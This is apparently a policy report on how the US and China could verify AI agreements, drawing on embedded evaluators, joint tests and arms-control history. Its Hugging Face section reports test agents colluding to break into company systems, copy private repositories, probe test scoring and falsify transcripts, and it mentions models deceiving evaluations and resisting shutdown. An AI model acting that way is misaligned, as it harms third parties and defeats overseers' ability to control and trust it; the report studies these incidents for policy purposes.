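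Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the step. Evaluators would get a badge and a company laptop and could publish their findings, though the company could black out sensitive passages, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

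Evaluators embedded in a company could do much to verify the more modest claims. They could watch a test, read the raw results, compare the tested model with the one on the company's servers, and see the models that the company uses only in-house. They could not prove that a model is safe, because they would have the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

The arrangements so far give evaluators less freedom than Amodei described. Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which Accenture owns.

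OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish its methods and conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

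The access also depends on the companies' consent. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI had regained access by mid-October. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but American companies' September pledge to use an independent evaluator is voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

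Under rules in force since August 2023, China's regulators can inspect public generative AI services without the provider's consent, and the provider must explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. China designed these powers largely to control what chatbots tell the public, and a regulator that is good at finding forbidden political content may know little about testing models for dangerous hacking skills.

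China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* gives more attention to frontier risks. A standards committee published it on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It discusses real cases in which models deceived evaluations or resisted shutdown. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at a state institute explained that the framework combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same article, an official from the regulator's technical centre said that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, and testing for contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components.

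The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Regulators could make parts of it binding later, and they already have the power to enter companies' premises. But by Concordia AI's count, only five of the ten leading developers publish safety results, so outsiders have nothing to check for the other five.

Neither system yet produces evidence meant for a rival. A Chinese regulator's inspection report might satisfy Beijing, but Washington would have to take it on trust. Chinese officials, in turn, have little reason to trust an evaluator that an American developer selected. American developers already worry that evaluators will pass secrets to domestic competitors, so they would be unlikely to admit one chosen by Beijing. Both governments might accept evaluators from a third country, but only if companies gave them enough access and let them report to both capitals.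 Amodei also expects checking to be difficult, and says that democracies should coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

### What joint tests have achieved

In 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. These subjects are fairly harmless, and anyone could download the model, so no institute had to reveal a secret or wonder whether it had the right weights.

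Later exercises by the wider network were more ambitious. In one, institutes tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin. They used people and AI models to grade the answers, and found that the AI grading still needed human checking. In another exercise, in 2025, they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, but focused on problems in the testing method rather than the models' scores. The institutes do not appear to have published an overall figure for how closely their results agreed. The exercises are therefore better evidence that governments can develop a common testing method than that they will reach the same conclusion about a model.

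Two honest laboratories testing the same model can't be expected to get exactly the same score. If the model has an even chance of completing each of 100 tasks, their scores will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20, through luck alone. With 1,000 tasks, that margin falls to about 4 points. A US-China agreement would have to set an acceptable margin in advance, or each government could treat an ordinary difference as proof of cheating.

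AISI has since agreed to cooperate more closely with Australia and Germany. IFP recommends that national AI institutes also build technical capacity for verification together. The United States and China could copy the first exercise almost exactly, using one American and one Chinese model that anyone can download. Each country would run the same harmless tasks on both models, and their engineers would work out why the scores differed. This would give them a tested method and a realistic margin of error without exposing anyone's best model. It would not show that either country tests its secret models honestly.

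### Checking that a human decides

The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions raise the same problem more clearly, because they concern how an armed force uses software, not how capable the software is. If China let American inspectors into a nuclear command post, they could see how many officers were on duty, what equipment the officers used and whether an order needed two people to act together, as it does for American missile crews. They could also watch an officer receive a warning, consult a superior and confirm an order.

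Inspectors could not easily see how the warning arose. An AI system might have chosen which radar signals to show the officer and which response to recommend, leaving a human to approve the only option on the screen. They would need to examine the software to find out, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival study the system it relies on to survive an attack.

Even a full examination would not be valid for long, because a military can change software in minutes, whereas replacing a banned missile takes factories and months of work. Equipment that required an officer's approval during the visit might not require it the next day. A hash could show whether the software had changed between two visits, but only if the host let inspectors record it and return. Armed forces also update software for ordinary reasons, so a different hash would not prove a breach.

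Governments could still offer each other partial evidence:

- **Doctrine.** A published rule shows what a military has told its own officers to do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. This wording is vague, and a rival cannot see whether officers follow it, but a government that secretly wanted the opposite would have to contradict its own orders.
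- **Procedures.** Staffing, training courses and chains of approval involve many people and are slow to change. If a military stopped training the officers who are supposed to confirm an attack, its rival might notice.
- **Exercises.** Observers could watch whether commanders have the time and information to refuse a machine's recommendation. If one officer approves 300 targets in an hour, each decision gets 12 seconds, and the human is hardly deciding anything.

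An exercise can embarrass a government by showing that its officers merely press a button, but a good performance proves little because the host knows that observers are watching. A test of a model has the same weakness if the model recognises it as a test. Doctrine and training are more useful because they also have to work when no observers are present.

This kind of evidence suits the nuclear pledge better than the broader one Bessent described after Shenzhen. Few people can authorise a nuclear launch, and they follow procedures that militaries rehearse constantly and rarely change. The broader pledge could cover thousands of drones, air defences and targeting systems, each with its own software, and Bessent's wording does not make clear which count.

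## Do agreements without legal force hold?

Inspectors can check whether a government is keeping a promise now, but they can't tell whether it will still do so once the promise puts it at a disadvantage. The best evidence on whether governments keep such promises comes from earlier political commitments, most of them about weapons.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

An informal agreement is quick to make, easy to change and can stay secret. It can still cover very serious matters. In October 1962 the United States privately promised to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which helped to end the Cuban Missile Crisis. No treaty recorded the promise, and the United States had removed the missiles by the following April. But a government usually faces lighter consequences for breaking a vague or secret promise than a clear, public one.

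Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish three things that make an agreement legally "hard": how precise it is, how strongly it obliges the parties, and whether an outside body can interpret and apply it. The US-China incident channel is soft on all three. The 1986 Stockholm Document on military exercises was not legally binding, but its terms were precise, including a provision that inspectors could bring their own binoculars.

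Guzman and Meyer, two American law professors, argue that states leave some agreements non-binding partly because punishing violations is costly. Making a promise binding raises the penalty for breaking it, which deters some violations. But sanctions usually leave the two countries worse off in total, because the country that imposes them loses trade too. Suppose a non-binding commitment has a 20% chance of being broken, and a breach would cost the two countries $10 billion in total. The expected loss is $2 billion. If making the commitment binding cuts the chance to 15% but sanctions add $5 billion to the cost of a breach, the expected loss rises to $2.25 billion.

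If the breach itself costs $1 trillion, the binding version has an expected loss of about $151 billion, compared with $200 billion for the non-binding version. The case for avoiding legal force therefore weakens as the possible harm grows. This supports the case for a treaty against an AI catastrophe, but only if legal force makes a breach less likely.

Some legal scholars doubt that legal force makes much difference. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses Guzman's comparison of a binding treaty to one written on special red paper, which everyone takes to mean that the promise is very serious. Governments can show the same seriousness in other ways, such as by staking their reputations. Raustiala partly agrees. In a 2005 article, Raustiala separated an agreement's legal form from how much it demands and whether anyone checks compliance. Governments trade these off, so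 a binding text may demand very little.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when doing so would save both sides money, because inspections thorough enough to assure one country that the other is not arming may also reveal how to attack it.

They model a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the state will keep its promise if

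[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that one side's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is what the cheating side gains by succeeding, and *c* is the cost of trying.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20%, *S* is $10 billion and *c* is $1 billion. If the agreement bans a weapon completely, a secret arsenal might be worth $50 billion, and monitoring has to catch at least 87.5% of attempts to cheat. If it only caps the number of weapons, a few extra might be worth $30 billion, and catching 37.5% is enough. If the host rejects any inspection that catches more than 60%, because its rival would learn too much, the two countries can agree on the cap but not on the ban.

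Coe and Vaynman find that without that second limit, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Their model does not include an agreement's legal form.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" draws its evidence from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. One of its cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If China refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, other states would similarly struggle to tell whether it was hiding a violation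 or protecting itself from spying.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They reached no agreement on aircraft, since a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stores were. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but the work inside it can change purpose quickly, like an aircraft factory's.

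Governments have sometimes found ways to inspect that reveal less than the inspections first proposed. When talks on banning intermediate-range missiles began in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, which led to the 1987 treaty, each side settled for less access, and the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

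Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and they acknowledge that records of internal Soviet discussions are scarce. Still, their account fits the history better than the idea that governments refuse inspections only when they plan to cheat.

### The Stockholm Document, 1986

The Stockholm Document is the clearest case of on-site inspection under a political commitment. It grew out of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which asked states to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The 35 participating states adopted much stricter rules in September 1986. According to the text, CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), the measures were "politically binding", and states had to:

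- give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks;
- invite observers from every participating state to exercises with at least 17,000 troops;
- announce any exercise with more than 40,000 troops in the previous year's calendar, and give a further year's warning if it would exceed 75,000.

A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could inspect from the ground or the air for 48 hours. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, and had to accept no more than three inspections a year, with no more than one from any one country.

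The text gave the inspectors diplomatic immunity by referring to an existing treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Governments that opened data centres to inspectors under a political commitment might be able to do the same instead of negotiating a new agreement on immunity.

Diplomats took almost three years to negotiate these rules. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) shows that they spent the first 18 months mainly debating the conference's purpose, and that a substantial result looked possible only when the Soviet Union indicated in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspections. According to Lundin, armed forces in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted inspections. The absence of a treaty did not make the negotiation fast, but it let the rules take effect about three months after the talks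 ended.

The United States tested the Stockholm Accord's rules in 1987. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise near Minsk with 15,000 troops, too few to require observers, but American intelligence suspected there were more. Four US Army officers then spent two days touring the area by jeep and helicopter (Los Angeles Times, *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers*, 1987). They were not allowed into command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the Soviet figure was right.

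By April 1988, states had carried out nine inspections, five by NATO members and four by the Soviet Union and East Germany. A British minister told Parliament that the inspections had produced no evidence of non-compliance (Hansard, 1988). Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, found that reports of 18 inspections suggested a general will to comply, despite rumours that some hosts had not respected the spirit of the rules.

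In 1990 the same group of states adopted the broader Vienna Document, also without legal force. They carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 visits to check reported data each year from 1992 to 2012, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*.

Russia gradually stopped cooperating. In 2021 it refused to explain its military build-up near Ukraine, saying it had no obligation to, though it admitted a Swiss inspection team to two border regions. Early in 2022, shortly before the full-scale invasion, it stopped hosting inspections, citing the pandemic (Hernández, 2023, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*). It has not resumed cooperation. Its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, complained that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence, which is almost exactly Coe and Vaynman's argument.

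The inspections did not prevent the war. Russia's refusals were a warning sign, but satellites had already shown the troops. Legal force probably would not have kept Russia in the Vienna Document, because Russia also suspended its participation in two binding treaties, one on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and one on long-range nuclear weapons in 2023. Most other states still apply the document, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

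The rules lasted 35 years between the main rivals, but they were fairly easy to keep because they did not require anyone to give up soldiers or tanks. After the first year, a West German officer at NATO said the alliance had learned little from the visits it did not already know.

The less ambitious approach achieved more at the time. In *Success or Failure?*, Lachowski and Rotfeld contrast it with talks on cutting forces in Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1987 and produced no agreement. They credit the confidence-building measures with opening the way to more substantial steps. The measures may have contributed to the binding treaty of 1990 that finally cut forces, but the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe probably contributed more.

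### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

The Iran deal required much more. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level normally used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

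None of the governments that agreed to the Iran nuclear deal signed it. The US State Department told Congress that the deal consisted of political commitments and that its success would not depend on whether it was legally binding, according to TheBlaze's *State Department Says Iran Nuke Deal Never Signed* (2015). The department was relying on verification and the threat to restore sanctions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the checking, although it was not a party to the deal. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides its powers into three tiers:

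| Source of the IAEA's powers | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Iran's safeguards agreement** | Binding | Still in force in 2025, though Iran restricted access after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June |
| **Additional Protocol**, which gives inspectors wider access | Iran applied it provisionally and never ratified it | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
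| **Extra measures in the deal**, such as watching centrifuge production | Political commitment | Iran stopped them in February 2021 |

Both sides of the Iran nuclear deal kept its main terms for more than two years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran was still applying its restrictions that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2018). It did not exceed the uranium limits until July 2019. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore UN sanctions. They could do this because a 2015 Security Council resolution backed the deal, which gave the penalties a legal basis that the main promises lacked.

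Critics blame the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal partly on the deal's lack of legal force. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that President Obama contributed to the deal's failure by making only a political commitment instead of seeking Congress's approval of it as a treaty. Testimony published by FDD (2018), an American think tank, pointed out that the United States could leave without breaking international law because the deal was not binding.

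The Iran nuclear deal could not have passed the Senate as a treaty. That would have taken up to 67 votes, and only 42 senators supported the deal in a September 2015 vote. Making it legally binding might not have kept the United States in it either, since the Trump administration left both the deal and the binding treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Iran's handling of inspections is better evidence that legal force matters. It ended the voluntary inspections in 2021 but kept allowing the binding ones, at least in part, for more than four years after that. An AI agreement could not build on existing binding inspections, because no international agency has a right to inspect data centres.

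Coe and Vaynman note that the Iran nuclear deal provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. They think incomplete monitoring can be enough, and that more might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. The monitoring worked and Iran was keeping the terms, but the deal failed because a new American president did not want it.

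### The nuclear reductions of 1991–92

Governments have also made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals without inspections. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

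The United States and Russia negotiated no text and set up no way to check compliance, yet both took thousands of warheads out of service, probably more than many treaties have removed. In 2004, however, a senior American official said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Without inspections, nobody could settle the question, and outside estimates of Russia's remaining short-range arsenal still vary from about 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

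Each government had its own reasons to act, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither wanted nuclear artillery shells scattered among new states or in the hands of rebels. This episode is the best historical support for Sheehan's idea of AI safety in parallel. It also inspired a broader change in thinking. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that during the 1990s many former supporters of binding arms control came to see voluntary transparency and joint projects to secure weapons as a faster way to reduce nuclear dangers.

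The cuts were quick, but they gave neither country any right to information from the other. This mattered little while relations were good. Once relations worsened, the United States had suspicions about Russia's weapons but no right to inspect them.

### The promise on commercial hacking, 2015

The closest precedent for a US-China AI agreement is the hacking agreement that Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. They said that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold regular talks between ministers and set up a hotline. They did not agree on any inspections, so each country had to rely on its own investigators.

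The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese interests. It counted about 60 successful break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 a month by May 2016. Judging by those figures, the promise appears to have worked.

Most of the decline came before the promise, however. FireEye dated its start to the middle of 2014. By then the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi had begun to reform the armed forces and crack down on corruption. Washington also threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. The promise may still have helped to keep the numbers low for a while.

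It did not last. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency had said that China had broken the agreement, and American prosecutors had charged two Chinese citizens over a long campaign against technology companies. China denied wrongdoing.

The agreement's wording made a breach hard to prove. It left both governments free to spy for national security, so stealing a jet engine design broke the promise only if the thief meant to help a company. An investigator can often trace a break-in, but not the motive. Any promise about AI that depends on a developer's or commander's purpose would have the same weakness.

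### Building the checks before the treaty

Scientists have sometimes built a verification system years before governments were ready to use it. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The agreement also allowed Soviet scientists to do the same near the American site in Nevada. American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan by July.

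The arrangement was limited because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and when it resumed in 1987 it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during tests. But the stations measured how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which helped researchers judge how small an explosion they could detect from far away. They also showed that Moscow would let American scientists work near one of its most secret sites. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's sites, which helped to complete new verification rules for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The treaty came into force in 1990.

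A larger project began in July 1976, when an international disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work on detecting nuclear tests (Conference on Disarmament, 1989). Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network is already operating, with about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories in place, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty comes into force.

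Governments can therefore build instruments and share data without a binding treaty, but a right of entry is harder to get. For AI, engineers from both countries could develop network taps and power sensors now, and leave the argument about access until later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends this kind of preparation. It calls for ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and for an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. With such preparations, according to the paper, the foreseeable problems should be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed.

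Daley adds that 20 years is too long for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The 1986 stations show that a small project led by a private group can get under way in weeks.

### A binding treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that legal force alone does not ensure compliance. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and, as one of its depositary states, helped bring it into force in 1975. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker.

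In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to inspect the site, and much of the truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Negotiators tried for years to add inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The technology was part of the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how equipment with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley explains that two features matter in their account: whether outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the company that owns it has trade secrets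 unrelated to weapons. Daley cautions that politics, including disputes about export controls, also helped to defeat the inspection plan.

One violated treaty does not show that treaties are useless, but statistical research is also discouraging. In 2022 Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, including security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results.

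This is evidence against relying on legal form alone, and it fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for penalties. It is weaker evidence on whether a political commitment would do better, because Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties without comparing them with informal agreements. Much of the research also concerns human rights and the environment, where a government's breach usually hurts its own citizens or the whole world rather than a particular rival, which would have more reason to respond.

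### When promises last

| Agreement | Legal force | How others could check | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stockholm and Vienna Documents** | None | Short-notice inspections | Worked for decades; Russia left in 2022 |
| **Iran deal** | None for the main promises | IAEA inspectors | Kept for over two years; the United States left in 2018 |
| **Nuclear reductions of 1991–92** | None | National intelligence only | Large cuts, which Russia may not have completed |
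| **Promise on commercial hacking** | None | Each side's own investigators | Fewer break-ins at first; American officials said China had broken it by 2018 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Binding | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |

Governments kept the four informal promises for as long as they wanted what the promises gave them. The two agreements with inspectors each ended when a government changed its mind and left openly, which inspections cannot prevent. Neither ended because the inspectors caught a secret violation.

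The Stockholm talks began in January 1984, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, so good relations were not necessary to start them. An article in War on the Rocks looks at a wider range of cases and also concludes that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

These cases probably make promises look more reliable than they are, because governments mostly make the ones they expect to keep. Suppose states could make 100 agreements, 20 of them easy to keep and 80 hard. They sign all the easy ones and only five of the hard ones. If they keep 90% of the easy agreements they sign and 20% of the hard ones, they keep 19 out of 25, or 76%. Someone who looked only at signed agreements might expect a hard one to have a 76% chance of being kept, when its real chance is 20%.

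Giving notice of military exercises was an easy promise to keep, and so is the incident channel, but a compute cap that holds back the leading country would be harder. The Iran deal is the only one of the four informal agreements that imposed strict limits with close inspection, and one party left it in less than three years. The four cases are therefore biased towards promises that are easy to keep, while Dodge and Hochberg's list of broken treaties has the opposite bias.

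### Where AI differs

The troops and warheads in most of these cases belonged to governments. Bush could order his own forces to take nuclear weapons off ships, but a president would need a law or a contract to make a private company give up an AI model. The hacking promise had a similar problem, since some of the accused Chinese hackers worked for private companies.

AI also changes faster than tanks, which have changed little since 1990. The participating states have updated the Vienna Document four times since then, most recently in 2011, and Russia has blocked further updates since 2016. Tests for dangerous AI will need revising much more often, through a process that neither government can easily block.

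Data centres also combine the features that made inspections hard to accept in the past. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve researchers, customers, spies and the armed forces. An inspector checking only the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. This risk grows as analysis improves, because a rival can store harmless-looking reports and draw new conclusions from them years later.

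Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. Fear of spying leads the host to offer less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. No one could determine from science alone how many were enough, and the two governments never agreed on a number.

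Daley's partial remedy is to design each check so that the host can see exactly what it reveals, and to have experts from both sides test it first. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a country was complying, but each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the inspector's staff.

Military uses of AI are closer to the older cases, because armed forces follow orders. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes the Vienna Document as a model for transparency measures on military AI.

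The Stockholm rules might also suit large training runs. Daley's main example is an agreement to declare any run above a certain size in advance and to let others monitor it, without limiting what anyone builds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s. Under Stockholm's deadlines, a rival would have 42 days' notice of a declared run. If the rival suspected an undeclared run in the first days of training, it could have inspectors in the country 36 hours later, with more than three weeks of training left.

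Inspectors under an AI agreement would have a harder job than the officers at Minsk, who only had to judge the size of an exercise. The leading country might also refuse to take part. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither government expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, since a country that expected this would have little reason to warn its rival.

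## Would such measures lower the risk of catastrophe?

How much a political commitment can help depends on the danger. An accident that looks like an attack, misuse by terrorists, a race that reduces safety work, and loss of control over a model have different causes and leave governments different amounts of time to act. A country could give notice of every large training run, as Stockholm-style rules would require, and still suffer a disaster that notice would not have prevented.

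### An accident that looks like an attack

American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping major cyberattacks under human control and setting up a hotline.

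The closest real case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. It meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

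Both companies were American, but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, Christopher LaRoche considered a similar incident between the United States and China. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but thought it unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

Suppose the agents had broken into a similar company in China. The real dates show how soon Washington could have explained.

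| July 2026 | What happened | What Beijing would have known if the target had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **11–13** | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, until the company noticed |
| **16** | Hugging Face announced the break-in | That someone had used AI to attack a Chinese company |
| **19** | An alarm led OpenAI to investigate its own agents | Nothing new |
| **20** | The two companies compared evidence and linked the cases | The first explanation, if Washington sent a notice that day |
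| **21** | OpenAI told the public | The same as everyone else |

The earliest possible notice would have reached Beijing nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Even that timing depends on the two companies talking to each other. OpenAI made the link by telling Hugging Face which passwords and keys its investigators had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them, and had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. An American company might hesitate to send such a list to a Chinese one, and the Chinese company might not want to reveal what its investigators knew.

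A notice on 20 July could have given the dates of the break-in and the passwords to change. It could also have said that an American developer's test agents were responsible, that no official had ordered the attack, and that the developer had stopped the test. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts of this kind in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The State Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre might run the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator might run the Chinese end.

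The Hugging Face case probably would not qualify under the proposal, which defines an incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The proposal would also keep arguments about who was responsible out of the channel, although that is what a government under apparent attack most wants to know.

Some of the notice would soon have needed correcting. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model. The first statement also said the agents wanted the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues later found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Investigators often revise early findings, but a suspicious reader might think the story kept changing.

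The Chinese company could have confirmed part of the notice by checking the dates and passwords against its own records. But a match would show only that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, not whether an American agency had ordered it, because that agency would have known the same passwords.

Somebody would have to study the agents' records to judge intent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, read unredacted transcripts, and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained parts that agents had falsified. The falsification was all small in scale, but a Chinese official could cite the figure as a reason to distrust the rest of the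 transcripts.

The evaluator METR acknowledges in The Decoder that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Neither the Chinese nor the American government is well placed to investigate, because Chinese regulators lack the skill and no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, as Asia Society notes.

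Even an accurate notice would have sounded like a poor excuse, because it would have said that an American company told a secret model to practise hacking, removed its safeguards and then lost track of it. Washington would be just as sceptical of a similar notice from Beijing. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI (The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). China denied the accusation. If it had instead blamed a runaway agent, few American officials would have believed it.

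A notice that an incident was an accident is useful only if the receiver thinks an attacker would be unlikely to send one. Suppose officials at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect a notice after 80% of accidents. If they expect a false notice after 20% of attacks, receiving one raises their estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%. If they expect a false notice after 60% of attacks, their estimate rises only to 57%. If governments regularly used the channel to report minor and embarrassing incidents, each would have a record to judge the other by.

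The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have started a war even if nobody had explained it, because the United States and China have put up with years of hacking. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. The news came out during Xi's September visit to Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). Australia is an American ally, so its restraint is weak evidence of what China would do.

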